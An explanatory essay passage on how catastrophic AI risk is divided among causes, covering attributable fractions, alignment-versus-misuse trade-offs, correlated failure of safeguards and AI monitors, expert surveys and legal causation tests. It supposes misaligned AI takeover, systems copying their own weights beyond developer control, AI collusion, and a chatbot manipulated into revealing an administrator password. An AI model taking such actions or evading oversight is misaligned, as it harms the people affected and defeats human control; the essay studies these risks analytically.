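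When risk accumulates, we also need to say how much of a cause we imagine removing. Each decision to deploy another AI system may add very little risk, while all the decisions together add a great deal. Vredenburgh points out that a precautionary rule might therefore permit each deployment considered alone but forbid the whole series. Shares of the risk also depend on whether we consider one deployment or all of them, since removing one might prevent almost no catastrophes even if removing all of them would prevent every one.

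Vredenburgh's other amendment broadens which outcomes count as an existential catastrophe. It would include a future in which AI systems took most of the resources and left people with miserable lives, because such a future could be as bad as extinction.

### Do the other causes stay the same?

Misalignment's 60% share assumes that removing misalignment would leave malicious users, safeguards and the risk of war unchanged. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* defines attributable fractions in which the other risk factors may change when someone intervenes on one of them, which is closer to what happens when a government adopts a policy.

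The layers in the survival model could affect each other. Cappelen and colleagues think that a serious accident might lead to a ban on dangerous research. Better oversight would prevent accidents, and so might prevent the ban. They suggest that people who put their hopes in a ban should prepare to use any accident to win support for one. Vredenburgh doubts that anyone could rely on this, because the accident would have to be bad enough to bring about a ban but still survivable for humanity. A regulator who deliberately left safety rules weak would also be using the victims as a means to an end.

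Alignment and misuse may be linked in a similar way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that people can hardly carry out a long, complicated plan with an AI system that doesn't do what they want. Alignment techniques make systems more predictable and useful, which helps people with bad aims as well as good ones.

The techniques can also serve goals their inventors didn't intend. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, and training makes the model produce more of what they prefer. A developer could use the same procedure to reward harmful behaviour. In representation engineering, researchers find the internal activity associated with a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it. A little extra training can also undo earlier safety training. *The AI Alignment Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, warns that aligning models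 better with our values may make them easier to realign with opposing ones.

There are several reasons to doubt that this effect is large. Companies train models to be harmless as well as helpful, which counteracts it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that a very capable system that aimed to resist misuse would probably succeed most of the time. They discuss only a few techniques and call the matter "necessarily speculative". Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, doubts Inchul Yum's stronger claim that progress on alignment is likely to make the world less safe overall.

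An extension of the 100-futures example shows how large the effect would have to be. Suppose the 100 catastrophes are among 1,000 equally weighted futures, so the probability of catastrophe is 10%. In 275 of the 900 safe futures, AI systems are dangerously capable and misaligned, and the safeguards fall short. Something in Q₁ is missing, so no takeover happens. There are also no malicious users, because nobody can get the systems to follow a plan, but every other component of the misuse pie is present.

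Making every system obedient would prevent 60 of the 100 catastrophes if nothing else changed. But obedient systems might attract malicious users, and so complete the misuse pie, in some of those 275 futures and in some of the 25 where only the takeover pie was complete.

| Futures that gain malicious users, out of 300 | Original catastrophes that still happen | New misuse catastrophes | Total | Change from 100 |
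|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 | −60% |
| 30 | 40 | 30 | 70 | −30% |
| 60 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 0% |
| 90 | 40 | 90 | 130 | +30% |

If malicious users appeared in a fifth of the 300 futures, they would cancel the whole benefit of alignment. Misalignment's attributable fraction, defined with malicious users held fixed, is still 60% in every row. The last column shows the effect of an alignment policy after people have responded to it.

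Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Companies already train their systems to be helpful, and those systems may be obedient enough to attract most of the people who would misuse them. If so, further progress on alignment would attract few more.

Some measures avoid this trade-off. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call measures "uniform improvements" if they reduce the risk of either takeover or misuse without raising the other. They think many social measures probably reduce both risks, such as slowing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments before deployment, and making companies check who their customers are.

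### Do safeguards fail together?

Developers usually rely on several layers of safeguards, hoping that one will work when another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the benefit of adding layers depends on whether they fail independently. If ten layers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail at once is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, and a single layer that failed 1% of the time would be safer than all ten.

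Most real safeguards are somewhere in between. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, explains how a common cause can defeat two barriers at once. Its description corresponds to this formula:

P(both fail) = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂

Here q_cc is the probability that a common cause defeats both barriers, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each fails for its own reasons when there is no common cause. Suppose q₁ and q₂ are both 1%. Without a common cause, both barriers fail 0.01% of the time. A common cause with a probability of 0.1% raises this to 0.11%. Removing the common cause would prevent 91% of the joint failures, even though it is only a tenth as likely as either barrier's own faults. Engineers can make common-cause failures less likely by giving the barriers different sensors, technologies or power supplies.

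Dung and Mai looked for common causes of failure by comparing seven alignment techniques with seven conditions under which they might fail. RLHF is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. Two related techniques, training with AI feedback and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, are vulnerable to the same five and to collusion between AI systems. Adding one of these three techniques to another therefore gives a developer little extra protection.

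Other combinations look better, such as representation engineering with AI debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. The only clear vulnerability these two share is that a system may generalise from its training in dangerous ways. Six of the seven techniques have that weakness. The exception is a proposed "Scientist AI" that would answer questions without pursuing goals of its own, but Dung and Mai expect it to perform worse than ordinary models, so companies would have a reason not to use it.

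The comparison is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. Two techniques that might fail under the same condition won't necessarily fail in the same case. But there is experimental evidence that AI models make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models improve, and warns that this could make AI systems less effective at checking one another.

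Similar errors can also remove much of the benefit of having several models do the same work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

These experiments concern exam questions and programming rather than attempts to stop a catastrophe, and people may not share the models' blind spots. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) considers a researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70%. If their errors are unrelated, together they miss only 6% of hazards. If the assistant spots only hazards that the researcher also spots, together they miss 20%, and the assistant adds nothing. An assistant with different weaknesses can therefore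 be more useful than a more accurate one that shares the researcher's weaknesses.

### Which causes do the routes really share?

Dangerous capability is the strongest candidate for a component that appears in every pie, though partly because of how people define it. Cappelen and colleagues define a technical plateau strictly, so that it rules out AI powerful enough to destroy humanity either through terrorists or by going rogue. They also consider a weak AI system that gives a powerful terrorist group the last bit of help it needs, and note that we could classify the result as a catastrophe with another cause. If we count it as an AI catastrophe instead, or accept Vredenburgh's argument about accumulating risk, some AI catastrophes would not require any single system to be extremely powerful.

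Race pressure could contribute to both misalignment and failed safeguards, and some theory and experimental evidence support this. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Armstrong and colleagues showing how the value of finishing first can weaken the incentive to be safe. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in which unsafe development was faster. Players responded to what their opponent had done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, but a simple game is only indirect evidence about companies and governments.

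Competitors can also limit a race themselves if the danger is plain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard* describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a common risk of disaster. They race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) thinks developers will want to avoid an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident because it could provoke strict regulation. The expert suggests that developers could police each other through a jointly owned insurance company, but was less sure about competition between countries.

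Even if race pressure contributes to every route, its share could be modest, because misalignment and weak safeguards can arise without it. Suppose that ending the race would remove both M and S from 40% of the futures in each row of the 100-futures example and leave the risk of war unchanged. This would prevent 36 catastrophes, made up of 10 of the 25 takeovers, 6 of the 15 misuse catastrophes, 14 of the 35 combined ones and 6 of the 15 with all three causes. Eliminating misalignment entirely would prevent 60, while removing only M from 40% of the futures would prevent 24 and removing only S from 40% would prevent 16.

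Weak security for model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, is another candidate. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that anyone who steals a model's weights is effectively in the same position as its designers and can retrain it for harmful purposes. They note that even the US National Security Agency, the CIA, Google and Microsoft have had severe security breaches. Weak security might also contribute to a takeover if a misaligned system could copy its own weights to computers its developer doesn't control.

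But many catastrophes wouldn't require a theft. Designers, or a government that controls them, could misuse a system they already have, and a misaligned system could do harm from its developer's computers. Users can get round a model's safeguards through the ordinary service, and Bengio and colleagues report that such attacks still succeed at a high rate. Some developers publish their models' weights, so nobody needs to steal them. Bengio and colleagues say there are fundamental limits to how well anyone can safeguard or monitor these open-weight models.

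Keeping all weights secret also has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that published weights currently help independent researchers study alignment and safety, and that secrecy could leave a few people with a dangerous amount of power. Better security could therefore reduce misuse by outsiders but increase the risk of misuse by insiders.

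## How should surveys that divide AI risk among causes be read?

Since 2020, researchers have asked experts about the causes of AI catastrophe in several ways. One group asked them to divide 100% among scenarios. Others asked for a separate probability for each risk, for the probability of an AI catastrophe alongside that of any catastrophe, or for views on where extra resources should go. None of the researchers asked directly for removal shares, the fractions of the risk that would disappear without each cause, and the answers can be far from those fractions.

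### Dividing 100% among scenarios

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent an online survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or something else, was the one that had happened. The answers are now mainly of historical interest, but the design shows the problems with asking people to sort overlapping causes.

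| Scenario | Definition |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little of what we value |
| Influence-seeking AIs | Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. Once these are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future |
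| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence. Cases where either of the first two scenarios also occurs don't count |
| War | A war between humans, made worse by AI developments, causes a catastrophe that would not have happened without those developments. Its proximate cause is deliberate human action |
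| Misuse | One or more people or groups intentionally misuse AI and cause a catastrophe. Misuse in a war that would not have occurred without AI developments doesn't count |

The war scenario uses two ideas of cause. AI developments have to pass a but-for test, but the scenario is named after the proximate cause, roughly the last important step before the catastrophe. The other definitions describe a course of events without a but-for test, so respondents have to decide what made it possible.

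Clarke and his colleagues acknowledged that their five scenarios were not clearly exclusive. Of the ten possible pairs, the exclusions largely separate three, and a fourth can't overlap because one scenario has a single AI system and the other has many. Each of the other six combines one of the three takeover scenarios with war or misuse, and respondents had no rule for futures that fit both. Suppose a war leads a government to hand its weapons to an untested AI system, which then seizes power. This catastrophe required both the war and the system's hostile goals, but a respondent had to put it under one heading. The results are therefore label shares, meaning the shares of risk that respondents put under each heading.

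The researchers also defined an existential catastrophe due to AI very broadly, as any that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Read literally, this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AGI would have prevented if somebody had built one in time. They meant to include such cases, but they admitted that their instructions should have made this clear, and at least one respondent remembers being unsure. Such a war wouldn't fit the war scenario, because no AI development made it worse, so it would have to go under "other".

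The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". These six medians total between 70% and 82.5%, because medians need not add up to 100% even when each person's answers do. Suppose three people each divide 100% among three scenarios, giving 80% to a different favourite and 10% to each of the others. The median for every scenario is 10%, so the medians total 30%. The mean for every scenario is a third, so the means total 100%.

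The real answers show the same effect. The median respondent gave the three takeover scenarios 50% in total, but the separate medians for those scenarios add up to 37.5% at most. On average, respondents gave 49% to the takeover scenarios, 26% to war and misuse together, and 25% to "other".

The respondents also disagreed a lot, despite the similar medians. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. The middle half of the answers for the superintelligence scenario ran from 5% to 20%. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain).

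Some respondents who explained what they had put under "other" described variations on the takeover scenarios, so a different respondent might have counted the same futures as takeovers. Also, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field. Clarke and his colleagues pointed out that these people might find the scenario just as plausible but expect another catastrophe to happen first. In that case the share has fallen because of pre-emption, and the superintelligence scenario could still happen if the earlier catastrophe were prevented.

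This survey therefore doesn't show that solving alignment would remove half of the risk. Some of the war and misuse futures may also have needed a misaligned system, which would make the share removed larger than 50%. Some of the takeover futures may have had a second route to catastrophe, which would make the share smaller.

### Rating each risk separately

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a much larger survey that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's ratings and reasons between rounds. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who took part from September to November 2025, 214 completed all three rounds. The researchers asked about 24 risks, using a list that one of them, Peter Slattery, and his colleagues had compiled from 74 earlier frameworks.

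For each of the 24 risks, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Each risk had its own 100 points, so an expert could give all 24 a 30% chance of catastrophe.

An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The full scale, published online by the research group MIT FutureTech, also includes a "global breakdown of truth and trust" and "authoritarian lock-in". The death of a tenth of humanity would be about 800 times the million-death threshold, and an outcome could meet the financial threshold without anyone dying. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

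The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. The first column of figures applies if organisations and governments carry on as they are, and the second if they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% confidence interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
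| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had a probability of at least 10%, so their probabilities add up to at least 180%. The total is about 250% if we use the exact figures for the five risks in the table and count the six risks below 10% at 5% each.

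These figures are separate probabilities that nobody has divided by the total risk, so a total above 100% doesn't show that some catastrophes needed more than one cause. It would show that if the figures were removal shares. Someone can similarly see a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 70% chance of a late train without contradiction, even though the two add up to 130%.

The total is the number of risks on the list that the experts would expect to turn catastrophic by 2030, about two and a half. A single disaster counts more than once if it falls under several headings. The total doesn't give the probability of at least one catastrophe, which could be as low as 21.5% if the other risks turned catastrophic only in futures where dangerous capabilities did too. If all 24 risks were independent, it would be at least 93%. *Prioritization of Risks* warns against inferring that a catastrophe is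 likely, because the researchers did not assess the joint probability and catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

We also can't turn the figures into shares by dividing each one by the total of 250%. That would give dangerous capabilities about 9% of the risk. But if the researchers had listed weapons and cyberattacks as two risks instead of one, the total would probably have been higher and the calculated share for dangerous capabilities lower, even if nobody's views had changed.

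The categories also overlap, as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon, while "dangerous capabilities" covers harm that could come about through misuse, misalignment or accident. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could plausibly belong under both. In terms of causal pies, "dangerous capabilities" is a slice, and "weapons and cyberattacks" is closer to a whole pie that contains this slice. "Competitive dynamics" comes earlier in the causal chain. The survey described it to the experts as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so it does much of its harm through other risks on the list.

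The comparison between the two columns is more useful here because it shows how much mitigation would change the risk. Mitigation lowers the probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 44%, and from competitive dynamics by about 58%. These figures have the form of an attributable fraction, except that the factor removed is the lack of sensible policy rather than a cause such as misalignment. The probability for AI misalignment falls by eight percentage points to 9%, so it must have started at about 17%. That is higher than the figure for false information, which is in the table only because the researchers ranked the risks by average severity across all five levels of harm.

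The researchers deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. They also can't tell why the estimated probabilities fell most for the more probable catastrophes. Perhaps these catastrophes are easier to prevent, or perhaps their probabilities could fall further because they started higher.

Two risks may have different ratings partly because different people rated them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Specialists may be especially worried about their own subject, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. The researchers chose people for their knowledge of the risks, not for a record of accurate forecasts.

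A reader could also mistake another set of percentages in the study for shares. All the experts, whatever their field, picked the three risks that concerned them most, and 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks. This is a percentage of people, and because each expert made three picks, the percentages could total 300%. The risks also ranked differently by concern than by severity, with overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it coming eighth by concern but 20th by severity.

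### Comparing AI with every other cause

Wave 9 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, is the survey that comes closest to asking for a removal share. It asked how much of the total risk of global catastrophe comes from AI, not how the risk from AI divides among causes such as misalignment and misuse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results for AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions).

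A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. This is close to the "tenth of humanity" in the 100-futures example, but an AI takeover that killed fewer people would not count. The forecasters considered a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

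| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of the total risk by 2100 | about 30% | 67% |

For a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, the median with rapid progress was 15%. The AI figure of 10% is two-thirds of this, which matches the 67% in the table, but the institute calculated the 67% differently. It divided each expert's AI probability by the same expert's total and took the median of the results. The two methods can disagree, as three invented experts show:

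| | AI-related catastrophe | Any catastrophe | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 2% | 4% | 50% |
| Expert 2 | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Expert 3 | 12% | 15% | 80% |
| Median | 10% | 15% | 50% |

The medians of the first two columns suggest a share of 67%, but the median expert's share is 50%. The institute's method is better because it compares figures that one person holds at the same time.

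The rise in AI's share from 30% to 67% does not mean that other dangers shrink when AI progress is fast. A respondent who puts the AI risk at 2% and AI's share at 30% implies a total risk of 6.7%, which leaves 4.7% for catastrophes without AI. One who puts the AI risk at 10% and the total at 15% leaves 5%. If these hypothetical respondents are typical, nearly all of the change in AI's share comes from the higher AI risk.

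The forecasters put the AI-related risk five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. Slowing down would therefore remove 80% of the risk if the two scenarios differed only in the speed of progress. But the forecasters estimated the risk they would expect if progress turned out to be slow, which is not quite the same as the risk if somebody slowed it. Progress might be slow because a war has destroyed the chip factories, or because governments are unusually cautious, and either would affect the risk in other ways. The Forecasting Research Institute says only that the scenarios help to "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress.

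Anyone who quotes a LEAP figure has to say which scenario it assumes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites expert forecasts of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 from the same wave, without mentioning a scenario. Both figures lie between those for slow and rapid progress, as we would expect if the forecasters were unsure which of the two would happen.

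#### Could any catastrophe be free of AI?

The institute's account of the survey describes the AI question in two ways. The introduction refers to a catastrophe "directly caused by AI", while the results are for an "AI-related" one. A nuclear war that began because AI had exposed one side's submarines would surely be AI-related, but many people would call the missiles the direct cause. In the 100-futures example, the first wording might cover only 90 of the catastrophes, while the second would cover all 100. The share of total risk attributed to AI could therefore depend on which phrase a forecaster had in mind.

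The experts who gave AI a high share of the risk argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without any AI is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a low share rejected this argument and treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right.

Both groups could be right about the facts. Suppose a natural pandemic kills a tenth of humanity in 2060, when every hospital, airline and government runs on AI. The catastrophe involves AI, as it involves electricity. But if the same virus would have killed as many people without AI, then AI is not a but-for cause. On the involvement reading, AI's share will approach 100% as people put it into everything, even if it never makes a catastrophe more likely. On the removal reading, its share rises only if some catastrophes would not have happened without AI.

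AI may also prevent some catastrophes, for example by speeding up vaccine design. Removing AI would then prevent the AI-related catastrophes but allow others to happen, so the total risk would fall by a smaller proportion than AI's share of the catastrophes, whether that share is 67% or 30%.

#### How far the threshold and the panel matter

LEAP forecasters also considered smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. If such an event did happen, the median chance that it would come by 2031 was 25%. Multiplying these medians gives roughly 15% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability, 21.5% by 2030, to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, even though their threshold for deaths was a million. This may be partly because they could also count intangible harms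 and harms that build up without any single event, but the two panels may simply have had different views.

An earlier tournament shows how large such differences can be. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to discuss existential risks, using the same 10% threshold for a catastrophe. Hadshar gives the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100:

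| Cause | Probability of catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% |
| AI | 2.13% |
| Biological | 1.8% |
| Any cause | 9.05% |

The organisers asked about "any cause" as a separate question. The three named causes total 7.93%, which is 1.12 points below the "any cause" figure. Other causes don't necessarily account for that gap, because medians don't have to add up and a nuclear war that AI helped to start might be counted under two causes.

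The AI experts in the same tournament put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, which is higher than the superforecasters' probability of a catastrophe from any cause. Dividing the experts' figure by the superforecasters' would give AI 133% of the risk, so both numbers in a share have to come from the same people.

### Asking where extra resources should go

The tournament's participants also said how they would spend money on the risks, and their answers did not always follow their forecasts. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, yet they gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000. When the survey after the tournament asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks, they gave the most to nuclear weapons and the second most to AI. Hadshar suggests that they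 saw AI as underfunded at the time, so an extra dollar would do more good there.

A survey from February 2026 asked about extra resources of this kind. The respondents were people invited to the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, and 59 of them allowed the organisers to publish their answers. They rated, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), whether people working on existential risks should direct more or fewer resources to each problem "on the current margin". Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, but they did not divide that figure among causes.

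"AI-enabled human takeover", such as a permanent authoritarian state, had the highest average, at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more effort on it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, but this doesn't show that respondents thought misalignment was a minor part of the risk. One said their answers mainly reflected which problems seemed most neglected. Someone could think misalignment accounts for 80% of the risk and still want the next grant to go elsewhere, because many people already work on it or because more money would not help much.

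The average for misalignment also hides a disagreement. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards devoting more resources to misalignment, while those who expected AGI later leaned clearly towards devoting fewer.

Critics of the survey said the question was unclear. Some respondents may have wanted to expand work on every problem, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one problem means less for another. Critics also objected that the summit's guests were a select group and that its organisers had recommended essays arguing for more work on human takeover. The organisers replied that the guests' votes soon decided which essays were prominent and that many people had probably answered before reading the essays, but they agreed that some influence was likely.

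### A checklist

Before repeating a figure such as "experts attribute 50% of AI risk to misalignment", it is worth checking the following:

1. **What counts as a catastrophe, and by when?** A million deaths by 2030 and a tenth of humanity by 2100 are different outcomes.
2. **What is it a percentage of?** It could be a percentage of AI catastrophes, of all catastrophes, of all possible futures or of the people who answered.
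3. **Where does a catastrophe with two causes go?** If respondents had to choose one heading, the figure depends on how they chose.
4. **Did anyone ask what would happen without the cause?** If not, the figure may only show how often the cause is present.
5. **What did respondents assume about everything else?** The speed of AI progress and the policies of governments can matter more than the cause in question.
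6. **Is it a mean or a median, and how far apart were the answers?** A median of 10% is compatible with some people saying 1% and others 70%.
7. **Did the same people supply all the figures?** Otherwise, a difference between two causes may only be a difference between two panels.
8. **Is it about the size of a risk or the value of doing more about it?** An answer to one of these questions says little about the other.

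## How does the law assign responsibility when several causes were needed?

A court deciding who caused a harm usually starts by asking whether it would have happened without the defendant's conduct. This is the but-for test, and the attributable fraction is based on the same question. The test is easy to apply to causes that worked only together. If a fire started only because one person spilled petrol and another dropped a cigarette, both acts are but-for causes, and neither person can avoid paying damages by blaming the other.

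The but-for test fails when there were more causes than were needed to produce the harm. Suppose two people carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. Removing just one of the fires would not have saved the house, so under the test neither person burned it down, and the owner gets nothing.

Judges have mostly refused to accept this. In Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway (1927), a locomotive had started one of two fires that merged, and nobody knew who had started the other. Wisconsin's supreme court made the railway pay for all the damage. In a similar 1920 case, a Minnesota court asked whether the railway's fire was a "substantial" element in the damage. This test gives a sensible answer, but it doesn't define what makes a cause substantial.

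### The NESS test

Hart and Honoré, in their 1959 book on causation in the law, described a cause as a condition needed to complete a set sufficient for the harm. In 1985 Richard Wright, an American legal scholar, developed this into the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, conduct caused a harm if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that actually existed and was sufficient for the harm. This is close to Mackie's INUS condition, but Mackie's fire experts also had to rule out any other sufficient set, which Wright's test does not require.

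For the two fires, the test works like this:

1. List the conditions that actually existed: the first fire, the second fire, a wooden house, a wind blowing towards it, and no firefighters nearby.
2. Find a set that was sufficient without the second fire. The first fire, the house, the wind and the lack of firefighters will do.
3. Take the first fire out of that set. A wooden house in the wind does not burn by itself, so the first fire was necessary to the set and was a cause.
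4. Do the same for the second fire, which was also a cause.

The second fire was burning throughout, but nothing in the test requires us to put it in the first fire's set.

Suppose an attack shuts down a hospital's computer network. The developer of an AI model skipped a test for malicious code, and so released a model that writes attack programs for anyone who asks. The deployer, a company that runs the hospital's appointment chatbot on the same model, carelessly gave the chatbot an administrator's password. A malicious user gets an attack program from the model, gets the chatbot to reveal the password, and uses both at the same instant, though either alone would have shut down the network.

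| Conduct | But-for cause? | A sufficient set that needs it | NESS cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer skips the test | No, the password was enough | Skipped test, user's attack, unpatched server | Yes |
| Deployer exposes the password | No, the program was enough | Exposed password, user's attack, no second login check | Yes |
| User attacks | Yes | Either of the sets above | Yes |

If the attack had required both the program and the password, all three would have been but-for causes and the two tests would have given the same result.

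The table lists only what each party did wrong, a restriction Wright insisted on. Running a chatbot is not careless, so the question for the deployer is whether exposing the password contributed to the harm.

### Forestalled causes and trivial ones

Suppose the user tries the password first, and the network is already down when the program runs. The program's set may seem complete too, which would make the developer a cause of a shutdown that had already happened.

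Wright answered with the example of a man who is shot dead just as he is about to drink poisoned tea. Any set of conditions in which the poison kills him must include his drinking the tea, and he never drank it. If he had drunk it but was shot before the poison acted, the missing condition would be his being alive when the poison took effect. Likewise, any set of conditions in which the program shuts down the network must include a working network. That condition was missing, so the skipped test did not cause the shutdown.

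The philosophers Richard Fumerton and Ken Kress objected that this reasoning is circular. We seem to put "still alive" into the poison's set only because we already know the bullet killed him. Wright replied that a set is sufficient in his sense only if every step in the causal process actually took place. Poison kills by doing particular things to the body, and here it never did them. This is a good reply when somebody knows the steps, but it takes causal laws as given, much as Strevens takes causal influence as given. It would be harder to apply to an AI system whose internal workings nobody can trace.

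Cases where both causes are omissions are harder. Suppose a company rents out a car with faulty brakes, and the driver hits a pedestrian without ever touching the brake pedal. Neither repairing the brakes nor pressing the pedal would have been enough on its own to prevent the accident. Wright thought the driver's omission was a cause and the company's was not, because brakes can't fail until somebody presses them. Other lawyers treat the two omissions equally. The same dispute could arise if an operator switched off a safety filter that would have missed the attack anyway. On Wright's view, the operator would be a cause and the maker of the filter would not.

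The objection about trivial contributions starts from a case where the NESS test seems to give the right answer. Seven factories each release one unit of poison into a river, and five units are enough to kill the fish. No factory is a but-for cause, because the other six would have killed the fish without it. But any five factories together release just enough to kill the fish, so each is a necessary part of a sufficient set, and all seven are NESS causes.

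Suppose one factory releases a hundred units and another releases one. Four of the hundred units plus the single unit also make a sufficient set, so the tiny release counts as a cause. By the same reasoning, a match thrown into a forest fire helped burn down the forest. Wright accepted that such small additions contribute, and held that whether anyone should be liable for them is a separate question. The American Law Institute's restatement of US tort law similarly excuses a defendant who made only a trivial contribution to a sufficient set.

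Many such cases would arise with AI. An old forum post about computer security may have helped the model learn to write attack programs, but no one thinks the person who wrote the post should compensate the hospital that was attacked.

### Proving that something was a cause

Courts have to apply these tests to incomplete evidence. In a civil case, the claimant normally has to show that the defendant's conduct was more likely than not a cause, which means a probability above 50%. A claimant who meets this standard receives full damages, even if the probability is only 51%, and one who falls short receives nothing.

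In Hotson v East Berkshire (1987), a hospital failed for five days to diagnose a boy's hip injury. Even with prompt treatment, he would have had a 75% chance of being disabled. The trial judge awarded him a quarter of the damages for the disability, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, awarded him none.

When the evidence comes from epidemiology, many American courts have used the rule of thumb that an exposure meets the standard if it more than doubles the risk. This is because the attributable fraction among exposed people, (RR − 1)/RR, passes 50% when the relative risk (RR) passes 2. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied the rule to Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and found that the claimants' experts had not shown that it more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

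Under this rule, the choice of study can decide a case. In the research by Hammond and colleagues, asbestos's share of lung cancers among insulation workers who smoked was 80%, which would be enough for a claimant to win. In the pooled cohort studies, the share among people exposed to both asbestos and smoking was only 28%, so a claimant would lose on that figure.

Greenland and Robins object that the rule treats the attributable fraction as the probability of causation, although the fraction leaves out cases that the exposure only hastened. In their leukaemia example the fraction was 25%, so a court that followed the rule would dismiss the claims of all 24 exposed people who fell ill. But if the ageing explanation were true, all of those claims would be sound, because the radiation would have hastened every case.

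A doubled risk can therefore be enough to meet the standard, provided the study is sound and the claimant resembles the people in it. But a smaller increase doesn't show that the exposure probably wasn't a cause. The 24 claimants don't necessarily deserve to win, because the mutation explanation fits the same figures, and if it is right, 18 of the claims are unfounded. A judge might reasonably dismiss the claims for lack of proof, but not on the ground that the probability of causation is 25%.

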